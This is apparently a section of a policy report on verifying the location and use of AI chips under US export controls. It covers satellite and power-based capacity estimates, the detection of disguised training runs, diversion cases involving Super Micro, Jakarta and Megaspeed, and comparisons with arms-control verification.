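The customer in the 2018 study was always the same computer in Frankfurt. When it connected to a website through a server in Chile, the connection would have come from the Chilean server's address. Even if landmarks had located that server to the nearest metre, the measurements would not have revealed where the customer was.

A chip that signs its replies is easier to check than a VPN server. A landmark can time its exchange with the chip directly, so nobody has to estimate the time added by a detour and subtract it. The machines in the VPN study had no signatures to identify them, and Weinberg and colleagues warn that a dishonest proxy could make the measured times shorter as well as longer. When a chip signs its replies, a relay can only lengthen the measured time, as long as the chip's key stays secret.

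VPN companies and chip smugglers also have different motives. Weinberg and colleagues point out that VPN companies had no particular reason to interfere with timing measurements in 2018, because hardly anyone was making them. A chip smuggler would know about the check and have a reason to interfere with it. The share of false locations among VPN servers therefore can't be used to estimate how many diverted chips a timing check would catch, or how many chips are in the wrong country.

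The resemblance is closer when the chip's owner rents it out. A company in Shenzhen can send work to a chip in Johor over the internet, much as the Frankfurt computer sent messages through Chile. The distance bound applies only to the chip, so it doesn't limit where the tenant could be.

A data centre could also try to locate the tenant by looking up the address from which the tenant logs in. If that address belongs to a VPN server, a database may repeat the country that the VPN company declared. Timing might correct the database, but it would locate the VPN server and not the person using it. Even the tenant's true location would not settle whether the operator needs a licence, because the November 2026 rule depends on where the tenant or its ultimate parent is headquartered. For example, an engineer at a Shenzhen company might log in from an office in Singapore.

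Locating a VPN provider's servers, however precisely, does not reveal who is behind the company. *Study Exposes Hidden Ownership, Security Flaws, and VPN Risks* (2025), published by Today's General Counsel, summarises an investigation by the Open Technology Fund, which supports work on internet freedom. The investigation linked several large VPN providers to Chinese nationals, although the companies were often registered in places such as Singapore.

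## What power, heat and satellite images show about a data centre

Satellite images can show which country a large data centre is in where network delays cannot. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* includes a picture of AirTrunk's data centre in Iskandar Puteri, Malaysia, with its cooling towers and exact coordinates. The building is clearly in Malaysia on the image, though Singapore is about 10 kilometres away. To rule out Singapore using network delays, an operator would need a landmark within about 20 kilometres of the chips, on the side away from the border.

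An export official who has located a building in a satellite image still needs evidence that a particular chip is inside it. Someone could get this by reading serial numbers inside, for example, or by checking that the building is the only data centre in the chip's feasible region. Electricity use and waste heat can also indicate how large the site is, whether it is running and, with a close enough sensor, what kind of computing it does.

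### Finding and measuring a site from above

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group identifies large AI data centres for a public database. Analysts look for cooling equipment around the building or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites show land clearing and new buildings, but counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

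The method works best for very large sites. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in use (90% confidence interval: 30–79%) and warns that many sites under 100 megawatts (MW) may be missing. The 1,000 H100s in the earlier Johor example would use about 1.4 MW, so their rooftop cooling might look like a large office block's.

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so cooling equipment is a guide to how much computing a site can support. Epoch AI's analysts identify the type of cooling unit, estimate its capacity from features such as the number and width of its fans, and calculate:

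IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that goes to the computing equipment. The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The analysts then estimate the number of chips:

Number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

These two overheads cover the ordinary processors, memory and networking that AI chips need around them. In Nvidia's GB200 servers, they multiply the power per chip by about 1.74.

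For one building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow in a permit corresponds to about 212 MW. Epoch AI has been able to check its estimates against a known cooling capacity in only two cases, and both estimates were almost exact. It expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure 80% of the time. That may be optimistic, because Epoch AI tuned its model partly on the same reference data it used to judge the model's accuracy.

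Misidentifying the cooling equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI once mistook the condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and arrived at an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts (1,500 MW), which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres can each hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

An analyst can also start from the power supply. At Colossus 1, a data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, the local utility had published a capacity of 150 MW for one substation. The Federation of American Scientists reasoned that another substation of similar size could deliver about the same. The utility's announcements supported this, since it expected to supply another 150 MW there. Estimates from the site's cooling equipment ranged from 200 to 500 MW.

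xAI's second Memphis site, Colossus 2, provides a useful check on chip counts. In August 2025 SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip industry, counted 119 chillers there and estimated that they could cool about 200 MW, enough for roughly 110,000 GB200s. SpaceX, which has since taken over xAI, later reported a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200s using about 210 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. The estimate was very good, but it depended on assuming the right type of chip, which the chillers could not reveal.

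### How many chips a 100 MW site could hold

SpaceX's figures work out at about 1.9 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI takes the 210 MW to mean the servers alone and adds 14% for other IT equipment, giving about 2.18 kilowatts per chip. (Strictly, a GB200 contains two GPUs, but Epoch AI finds that companies quoting GB200 counts usually mean single GPUs.) The older H100 needs less power. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts 100,000 of them at 139 MW of IT power, or 1.39 kilowatts each.

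Suppose an analyst learns that a site can draw at most 100 MW and that it uses GB200s. Cooling and other building systems take some of the power. Epoch AI normally assumes that a site's peak power is 1.2 times its IT power if one of the largest cloud companies runs it, and 1.4 times otherwise. On these assumptions, the IT equipment gets 71 to 83 MW, enough for about 33,000 to 38,000 chips.

If the analyst does not know the chip type and the site could be full of H100s, the upper figure rises to 60,000. If the 100 MW is an estimate from counting cooling units, the error factor of 1.4 also applies. The range for IT power is then 55 to 108 MW around a central estimate of 77 MW, which corresponds to 25,000 to 77,000 chips.

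Estimating a data centre's capacity from its electricity meter adds uncertainty, because data centres rarely use all the power they could. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI, so a site that draws 100 MW on average would have a capacity of 125 to 167 MW.

| What the analyst knows | IT power capacity | Possible number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum supply of 100 MW, GB200s | 71–83 MW | 33,000–38,000 |
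| Maximum supply of 100 MW, GB200s or H100s | 71–83 MW | 33,000–60,000 |
| About 100 MW from counting cooling units, GB200s or H100s | 55–108 MW | 25,000–77,000 |
| Average draw of 100 MW, GB200s or H100s | 89–139 MW | 41,000–100,000 |

All four ranges are calculated for a full building. For Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI reduces its estimates because companies there reportedly fill only about 76% of the racks. A new building could have all its cooling in place and no chips at all. The upper figures are firmer, but they limit only how many chips can run at full power at once. An owner could install more and run them slowly or in turns.

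Even the narrowest range is too wide to apply the threshold in BIS's November 2026 rule. That threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, which need roughly 1.1 MW of IT power. A restricted company could rent that much of a 100 MW site without noticeably changing the estimate.

### Heat as a sign of activity

Waste heat can show outside observers that a site is running, even without access to its electricity meter. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists one building as operational partly because a satellite image from June 2025 shows coloured smears where cooling fans were turning. In March 2026, the same building had what looked like water vapour above some of its towers. A newer building nearby had towers but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so the analysts did not count it as fully operational.

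The warmth itself can also be measured. The Decoder describes an Arizona State University study of data centres around Phoenix, which found that the air downwind was on average 0.7 to 0.9 °C warmer than the air upwind. The effect extended about 540 metres.

Heat is little help in identifying the chips that produce it. A megawatt of old H100s gives off as much heat as a megawatt of new GB200s or ordinary web servers. Epoch AI infers the type of chip at Horinger from company statements and what Huawei was producing at the time.

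### Recognising training by its power use

Some researchers have tried to tell what a chip is doing from rapid changes in its power use. Training repeats a cycle in which the chip runs the model on some data, works out how to adjust the model's numbers, and updates them. Inference, which means using a finished model, needs only the first of these steps. The update tends to draw less power than the rest of the cycle because the chip spends much of that step waiting for data from memory.

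The clearest laboratory result is in Gargiulo and Kulp's *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026). They clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 other workloads. A program then sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work, with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it.

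Accuracy fell when Gargiulo and Kulp disguised the training. The hardest disguise to detect adjusted only a small part of the model and mixed those updates with ordinary inference. The original program classified it as training 30 to 74% of the time. Training the program on three other disguises raised this to between 48 and 88%, and a rule for detecting the brief dip during an update raised it to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69%. All the recordings came from a single GPU, so the results may not apply to other chips.

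Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested more kinds of hardware, using the chips' own readings of power, temperature, memory use and similar quantities, taken once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU. Their program distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 43–87% on the hardest disguised workloads. A program that learned on one type of data-centre GPU was usually more than 90% accurate on another, but one that learned on a gaming GPU was often less than 50% accurate on data-centre chips. The method also assumes that the operator cannot falsify the readings, and ensuring this would require protected hardware.

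*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a program, tested on an H200, that learned what the operator's declared work looked like, rather than what training looks like, and raised an alarm at anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. But if the operator slipped about a minute and a half of training into the half-hour recording of declared work that set the alarm threshold, the program missed one kind of hidden training entirely and produced no false alarms that would have revealed the problem.

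An inspector is more likely to get a meter on a building's main supply than a sensor on every chip. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks this rhythm as it drifts. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the method still detected at least 87% of these runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, training with this disguise took 93 to 267% more computing to reach the same result.

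These figures for whole sites come from simulated power data, and nobody has yet tested the method on a real data centre. The method detects a regular rhythm, so other work with a similar rhythm can trigger it. An operator with enough batteries could smooth out the rhythm altogether.

### How much computing a power reading allows

Power use is a poor guide to the amount of computing, even on a known set of chips. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, describe the relationship as

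P = rF + P₀

where P is the power, F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each operation takes, and P₀ is the power used for everything else. An outside meter measures only P. The operator can change r by choosing different number formats, data or voltages, so the same reading could come from a few expensive operations or many cheap ones.

If declared work could plausibly use between 1 and 1.5 units of energy per operation, an operator could do it with 1 unit and spend the other half unit on hidden work, and the total would still be plausible. From measurements on Nvidia A100 GPUs, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that in the worst case a power reading could not rule out hidden computing equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity for the declared type of work. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work can use a faster number format. Their worst case combines the conditions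 most favourable to a cheating operator, which may not all be possible at once, but they constructed a schedule that could hide at least 0.41 times capacity. The most restrictive checks they considered, which included repeating the declared work under observed conditions, reduced the worst-case figure to 0.059.

### Workload type and end use

Training and inference are physical processes, but end use in export law depends on who benefits from the computing and for what purpose, so even a classifier that perfectly distinguished training from inference would leave the legal question open. The November 2026 rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which also need training, so a training trace could come from an exempt use. An inference trace doesn't show that a customer is permitted either, because a Shenzhen tenant that only runs finished models can still exceed the rule's threshold.

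The owner of a data centre, or whoever benefits from its work, can change without affecting its power use, heat or appearance in satellite images. If a Malaysian hospital and a foreign army each paid to fine-tune the same model on the same data, the current in the cables would be the same.

Most of the power experiments are meant for possible agreements that would limit AI training itself. Workload type would matter much more legally under such an agreement than it does under export rules, but power traces still would not replace location checks. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists workload classification and chip location verification as separate problems.

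### Declarations that physical evidence can contradict

In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 was running as the world's first gigawatt-scale training cluster, as Teslarati's *Elon Musk's xAI brings 1GW Colossus 2 AI training cluster online* reported. But Epoch AI's satellite image showed only about 350 MW of cooling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The 550,000 Nvidia chips xAI advertised for the site would need about 1,200 MW at 2.18 kilowatts each, and 350 MW of cooling could support at most about 160,000 of them. Epoch AI says actual cooling capacity can be up to twice its estimate, but even 700 MW would have been far too little for all the chips. By June the site had grown to an estimated 946 MW.

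The image contradicted a claim about how many chips could run, but it could not have shown whether xAI had the rest in storage. That would matter to an official looking for missing chips.

Images can also contradict a claim about construction. In April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. The steelwork was only nearing completion in August, so the announcement was premature unless Khazna meant something else by it. Moving fans could likewise contradict an owner's claim that a site is shut down, and a power trace could contradict an operator's claim to run only inference.

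Aerial photographs can reveal a breach of a rule about visible equipment, but they can't show a lease or a shareholding. xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus 1, but photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. The Federation of American Scientists calls this a clear violation, and xAI began removing turbines after residents complained.

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all of Colossus 1's computing capacity, while the chips remained the property of SpaceX's AI business. A satellite image from 15 June shows no major changes since February, apart from some solar panels beside the site. Epoch AI could name the new tenant because the companies had announced the deal. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* still lists the Omaha site's user as "speculative", even though its cooling estimate closely matched the permit.

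## Export cases in which place and legal status came apart

Many export cases, unlike the Colossus 1 deal, involve an accusation that someone hid the identity of the buyer or user. US prosecutors say servers built by Super Micro went secretly to China. In Jakarta, servers stayed where their owner installed them while a company in Shanghai used them. Investigators are still trying to work out who controls Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and where its chips are. Nobody is known to have run a timing check on any of these chips, but we can work out what a correct distance bound would have shown.

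### The Super Micro servers

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men linked to Super Micro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to China. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder, Ruei-Tsang Chang, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. On 8 December, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced a new version of the indictment that adds a Chinese executive, Shuwei Shao, and ties the scheme to Megaspeed and its customers. Prosecutors allege that the conspirators showed inspectors non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China.

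Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The allegations against Liaw, Chang and Shao are unproven. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and the other two are fugitives.

A timed reply from the real chips could have helped detect the diversion. Suppose the paperwork had placed the servers in Kuala Lumpur when they were in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, a signal would take about 17 milliseconds to travel from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen and back. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur had required a signed reply within 12 milliseconds, every diverted chip would have failed the test. The replicas would also have failed, because they contained no working chip to sign a reply.

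If inspectors had just seen rows of servers in a building but none of the chips ever responded from nearby, an official would have had a good reason to go back, though the failed check would not have proved that the chips were in China.

A landmark closer to the chips could have provided stronger evidence. All the land within 150 kilometres of central Hong Kong is in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau. A signed reply within 1 millisecond to a landmark there would therefore show that the chip was somewhere it needed a licence. However, the holder could delay or block the reply, so an official could not count on getting it in time.

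The buyer's identity was also in question. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) summarises the new allegations, drawing on the Justice Department and the Associated Press. Super Micro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in about February 2025. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company, and said in a text message that Megaspeed was the real buyer.

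If those servers had been delivered to Japan and stayed there, a landmark in Osaka could have shown that they were not in China. The buyer's name on the order would still have been false. Megaspeed was not yet on a US blacklist, so the legality of selling to it outside China would have depended on other facts, such as where its ultimate parent was headquartered and whether the seller knew the servers would go on to China. The prosecutors' evidence for the buyer's identity includes text messages.

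### Blackwell chips in Jakarta

In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai, had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, then its most advanced, in a data centre in Jakarta. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat already had INF Tech as the customer when it bought the servers, 32 racks with 72 chips each, for about $100 million. The seller was Aivres, a Californian server company partly owned by Inspur, a Chinese server maker that was on a US blacklist. INF Tech told the newspaper that it did no military research and complied with US export controls.

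The arrangement seems to have been lawful under the rules BIS was applying. Indonesia was not a country for which advanced chips needed a licence. Since November 2023, chips going to other countries had also needed one if the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, but the recipient here was Indosat. INF Tech only rented computing power, which BIS had said since 2009 was not an export. The rule that now covers remote use came a year later.

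In May 2025, BIS warned that a provider could still need a licence if it knew that a Chinese customer would use rented chips to train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The legality of INF Tech's rental depended on whether it trained such a model, and no public evidence suggests that it did.

A strict reader of the regulations could also argue that the sale to Indosat needed a licence. In January 2025, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to almost every country, including Indonesia. BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and never enforced it, but did not formally rescind it until the November 2026 rule. A company that relied on the May announcement would have had a strong answer to this argument.

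Indosat's ownership also affected whether the sale needed a licence. Its controlling shareholder is a joint venture between Ooredoo of Qatar and CK Hutchison of Hong Kong. Ooredoo treats Indosat as a subsidiary in its accounts, so the ultimate parent is presumably in Qatar. If the parent had been CK Hutchison, the sale would have needed a licence, because BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China.

Timing works unusually well in Jakarta because foreign territory is so far away. If a chip replies to a landmark server in the city within 3 milliseconds, it is at most 450 kilometres away, even if the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. The nearest foreign land, Australia's Christmas Island, is about 490 kilometres away, so the reply would confirm that the chip was in Indonesia. It would not have shown an official that the chip's user was in Shanghai.

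Indosat could still have used that answer to show that it had not resold the racks to INF Tech and shipped them to China, which would have required a reexport licence. To check the rest of the arrangement, an official would have needed the rental contract and some evidence of what INF Tech was doing with the chips.

### Who is behind Megaspeed

Megaspeed rents out computing power. According to business filings described in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), the company was founded in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023, and its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024.

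Company filings list Swiftdata, another Singapore company, as Megaspeed's sole owner, and the same two Singapore citizens as the only officers of both companies. The filings do not establish who controls Megaspeed or who paid for its chips. Alice Huang's term as managing director ended in late 2023, according to media reports cited by AsiaOne. But ChinaTechNews's *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) describes her as chief executive when US and Singaporean officials interviewed her in June 2025.

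The December indictment refers to an unnamed "Owner-1" of Megaspeed. Inquisitr reports that the Associated Press found the description appears to match Alice Huang. Prosecutors do not name her or accuse her of a crime. They allege that Shao, who is believed to be in China, financed the purchase of servers for Megaspeed and its customers. If true, that would be a reason to look more closely at who controls the company, though financing a purchase does not make someone the buyer's ultimate parent.

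The location of its ultimate parent's headquarters could affect the legality of nearly everything Megaspeed bought. If the parent was headquartered in China, deliveries of advanced chips to Megaspeed since November 2023 would have needed a licence, even if the chips never left Singapore or Malaysia. If the parent was headquartered in Singapore, many of the same deliveries might not have needed one. Landmarks around Johor would have received the same replies from the chips in either case.

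### Megaspeed's chips and sites

Reuters reviewed internal records of about $13.3 billion in Megaspeed deals from 2024 and 2025 (The Straits Times, *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals*, 2026). The total includes loans, deposits, amendments and overlapping transactions, so it is far more than the company spent on chips. Reuters could not establish which deals went ahead, who used all the equipment, or whether anyone obtained the necessary licences.

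Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, recorded large orders with Aivres, which sold the Jakarta servers. The main orders for H100 and H200 chips total about 6,500 servers at roughly $244,000 each. At that price, each server probably holds eight chips, which would make about 52,000 chips in all. The records also include leases and proposed leases at several Malaysian data centres, one of them for 96 megawatts over seven years, while Megaspeed's website lists only two data centres.

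With a timing check, an official could have established part of what Reuters could not. If all 52,000 chips had sent signed replies to a landmark in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, the official would have known that none was in China. If only 30,000 had done so, the official would have known which 22,000 to ask about. Some of those might have been in storage, and others might never have been delivered.

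Electricity use could have provided a second check. Epoch AI gives a figure of 1.39 kilowatts for each H100. If the H200 needs about the same, 52,000 chips would use roughly 72 megawatts. If Megaspeed's sites had drawn only a small fraction of that, most of the chips could not have been running there at full power.

In Soeriaatmadja (2026), *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, an unnamed senior official says that police searched the subsidiary's premises earlier in 2026 at the request of the US Federal Bureau of Investigation. They found server racks that seemed never to have been unpacked, and no GPUs. The official alleges that most of the Nvidia hardware Megaspeed's companies bought was probably shipped to Indonesia, and says investigators believe that much of it then went to China. The empty racks are consistent with this account but do not show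 where any chips went, and neither would a chip's failure to answer a landmark's challenges.

There is better evidence that one rack of Blackwell chips reached Shanghai. *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Found in a Shanghai Data Center* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Bloomberg found a filing in which Shanghai Shuoyao, a company, pledged the rack as collateral for a loan of about $14 million. Bloomberg used the serial number in the filing and a public warranty database to trace the rack to its manufacturer. The data centre has links to Alice Huang and Megaspeed. Shuoyao says its ties to Megaspeed are "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation" (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*).

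In this case, a property filing revealed the rack's location. The filing also indicates who had the right to pledge the rack, which a timing check could not have shown. It does not establish how the rack reached Shanghai or that Megaspeed supplied it.

### A tenant that pays for the hardware

Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, appears more often than any other customer in the Reuters records. Two entries from March 2025 describe refundable deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and $1.52 billion for 440 systems, all with Blackwell chips. Both deposits come to about $3.45 million per unit.

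A few months later, Speedmatrix recorded an order for 249 Blackwell modules at about $3.2 million each, or $3.8 million with additional components. If the units are comparable, Apex's deposits were roughly equal to the full price of the hardware. Deposits that large would be relevant to a lawyer deciding whether a lease was really a sale, but they do not make Apex the owner, because a customer can put down a large deposit as security and get it back. The records also do not establish that these deals were completed.

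In 2025, Apex, which had a Chinese parent, needed a licence to take delivery of advanced chips in Malaysia but generally did not need one to rent them. Determining whether Apex was renting the chips or had in effect bought them would require the contracts and bank records.

In November 2026, BIS put Apex, Megaspeed and five related companies on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive certain US-controlled goods. These seven need one for every item under the Export Administration Regulations, and BIS will presume that applications should be refused. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not find that any had occurred. Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate committee in December that his company had not found evidence of diversion by Megaspeed.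 Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that it is conducting an internal inquiry.

The listing affected companies that had no part in the alleged diversion. DayOne, a data centre operator, ended its relationship with Speedmatrix after the listing, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). After the listing, suppliers also needed a licence to deliver even an ordinary US-made network switch to Speedmatrix, whether or not any of Speedmatrix's chips had moved.

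### The cases compared

The table treats the Shanghai rack separately from Megaspeed's other equipment, because its location is better documented and its connection to Megaspeed is uncertain.

| Case | Place of the chips | Owner | User | Rule then in force | What a distance bound would have revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | China, according to prosecutors | Allegedly hidden behind a pass-through company | Allegedly customers in China | Licence needed for China | The chips were not near a declared site outside China |
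| Jakarta servers | Indonesia | Indosat | INF Tech of Shanghai, remotely | No licence enforced for Indonesia; ordinary rental not controlled | The chips were in Indonesia and not in China |
| Megaspeed's Southeast Asian orders | Partly unknown; sites planned or leased in several countries | Megaspeed companies on paper; control disputed | Alibaba's Apex under several contracts; others unknown | Licence needed for China or a Chinese-owned recipient; ordinary rental not controlled | Which responding chips were still in Southeast Asia |
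| Blackwell rack in Shanghai | Shanghai, according to a loan filing | Apparently Shanghai Shuoyao, which pledged it | Not established | Licence needed for China | The rack was not at any declared site in Southeast Asia |

A distance bound would have been most useful for the Super Micro servers and the Shanghai rack, because in both cases someone had apparently moved controlled hardware to a country where it needed a licence. For the Jakarta servers, it would have confirmed their location, which nobody seriously disputed. For Megaspeed, it could have reduced the number of chips that investigators had to look for, but it would not have shown whether the remaining chips belonged to a Chinese company.

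### The cases that nobody caught

These cases are a poor guide to how often each kind of violation happens, because they are only the ones that were discovered. Investigators and reporters had text messages, a loan filing, leaked business records and at least one participant willing to plead guilty. A smuggler who left fewer traces might also have hidden the chips' location more carefully, so a check that would have caught the Super Micro servers might miss that smuggler's servers.

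Enforcement figures also depend on where officials look. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, reports that six of the first seven US export enforcement actions of 2026 involved Entity List violations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had also added no one to the list since October 2025. A buyer who used a new company with an unfamiliar name was therefore less likely to appear in the figures, even if the chips ended up in the same place.

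Those figures also omit lawful arrangements, which would not normally lead to a prosecution. The Jakarta rental, for example, became public because journalists investigated it. Counting prosecutions would therefore exaggerate how much of Chinese access to advanced chips depends on smuggling, and how much of it a location check could prevent.

Widespread timing checks would also bias enforcement toward smuggling. If BIS sent investigators where checks failed, it would find more smuggled hardware but could still miss a prohibited customer renting chips in a building that passed every check.

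## How arms control treaties connect measurements to legal findings

Arms control officials have faced a similar gap between measurements and legal findings for decades. A seismometer can record a tremor and a satellite can photograph a bomber, but officials need a rule before they can treat either as a treaty breach. The agreements in the table contain such rules, although only two are in force.

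| Agreement | What it restricts | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | The spread of nuclear weapons | In force since 1970 |
| SALT II (1979) | US and Soviet long-range missiles and bombers | Never ratified |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Chemical weapons | In force since 1997 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | Nuclear explosions | Not in force |
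| New START (2010) | US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | Expired in February 2026 |

### Responsibility for a place

Article I of the *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996) requires each member to prevent nuclear explosions "at any place under its jurisdiction or control". Lawyers usually read jurisdiction as legal authority and control as actual power. A state can control a military base abroad, or land that its army occupies, without owning either. It therefore cannot excuse a test there by pointing out that the site is outside its borders.

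Members must also pass laws that bind private people and companies. Article III, in the treaty text published by the test-ban organisation, the CTBTO (2023), requires each state to prohibit them from carrying out explosions on its territory, in other places under its jurisdiction, and anywhere under its control. Each state must also prohibit its own nationals from carrying out explosions anywhere, but this duty covers only "natural persons", meaning human beings. If an agreement on AI chips copied this wording, China would have to regulate a Chinese engineer working in Johor, but not necessarily the Johor operations of the engineer's employer.

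The treaty also has rules for inspecting places that one state controls on another's territory, such as a base. If both states are members, the controlling state has the duties of the inspected state, and the host must help. If only the controlling state is a member, it must do what it can to get the inspectors in. If only the host is a member, it must try to arrange access and, if it fails, show that it tried. Inspectors who have a site's coordinates still need these rules to determine which government to ask.

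Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state's duties also depend on ownership and history. A member must destroy the chemical weapons that it owns or possesses, those in any place under its jurisdiction or control, and those it abandoned on another member's territory. Japan's army left hundreds of thousands of chemical shells in China at the end of the Second World War. Japan has to pay for destroying them, and it has done so at a plant in Jilin province since 2014. This duty depends on who abandoned the shells, so knowing their exact locations would not show which state has it.

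The convention also considers purpose, which is similar to "end use" in export law. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Phosgene, for example, was used as a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Inspectors cannot measure intentions, so they compare what a factory holds with what its declared business would need.

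Applied to chips, "jurisdiction or control" would make Malaysia responsible for a data centre in Johor. It is less clear whether the phrase would make China responsible for a Shenzhen company that rents the chips. The company decides which programs run, but the treaties refer to a state's control of a place, and the company's lease does not give China control of the data centre. An agreement on AI chips would need a separate clause on remote use.

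### Locating an explosion and judging it

The test ban has wide support but cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026, according to CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), but nine of the 44 are still missing. They include the United States, Russia and China, as Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states’ refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reports. (Russia had ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023.)

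The organisation already runs most of the treaty's monitoring network, with 307 of a planned 337 facilities certified by February 2026. They detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-pitched sound in the air, and sample the air for radioactive material. A data centre in Vienna combines the readings and estimates each event's location. It draws an error ellipse around the estimate, an oval that should contain the true position with a stated probability, such as 90%. It also screens out events that appear natural and reports how well each event meets the screening criteria.

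The treaty's protocol leaves "final judgements" about the nature of an event, including whether it was a bomb test, to the member states rather than to the data centre. The states can also use their own satellites and other intelligence.

Once the treaty is in force, a state that suspects a test will be able to request an on-site inspection. The procedure has several steps:

1. The state sends its technical evidence to the Executive Council, a body of 51 member states.
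2. The state under suspicion has 72 hours to explain.
3. The Council votes within 96 hours of the request, and at least 30 members must approve.
4. A team of up to 40 people arrives within six days of the request. It cannot include nationals of either the accusing or the accused state.
5. The team reports its factual findings, and the Council considers whether the state has broken the treaty.

The inspection area can be no larger than 1,000 square kilometres, and no two points in it can be more than 50 kilometres apart. The monitoring network therefore has to narrow down the location before inspectors can start. A reply from an AI chip with a 1-millisecond round trip, at the speed of light in a vacuum, only places the chip within a circle with a radius of 150 kilometres, which covers about 70 times the permitted area.

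### The Kara Sea event

On 16 August 1997, seismic stations recorded a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic island where Russia has its nuclear test site. Russia had signed the test ban less than a year earlier. At the end of August, US officials said the event had "explosive characteristics", according to the Arms Control Association. Russia's atomic energy minister called it an ordinary earthquake.

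A prototype of the treaty's data centre, then in Virginia, located the event automatically about an hour after it happened. *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997* (Ringdal, Kværna and colleagues, 1997) describes how scientists at NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, checked the result. The most important station in the region was out of service for repairs, and the prototype centre's initial analysis had not ruled out a location on land. The scientists collected records from other stations, including some outside the treaty's network, and placed the event under the Kara Sea, at least 100 kilometres from the test site, with an error ellipse extending about 10 kilometres from its centre. The automatic estimate was only about 30 kilometres from their best estimate.

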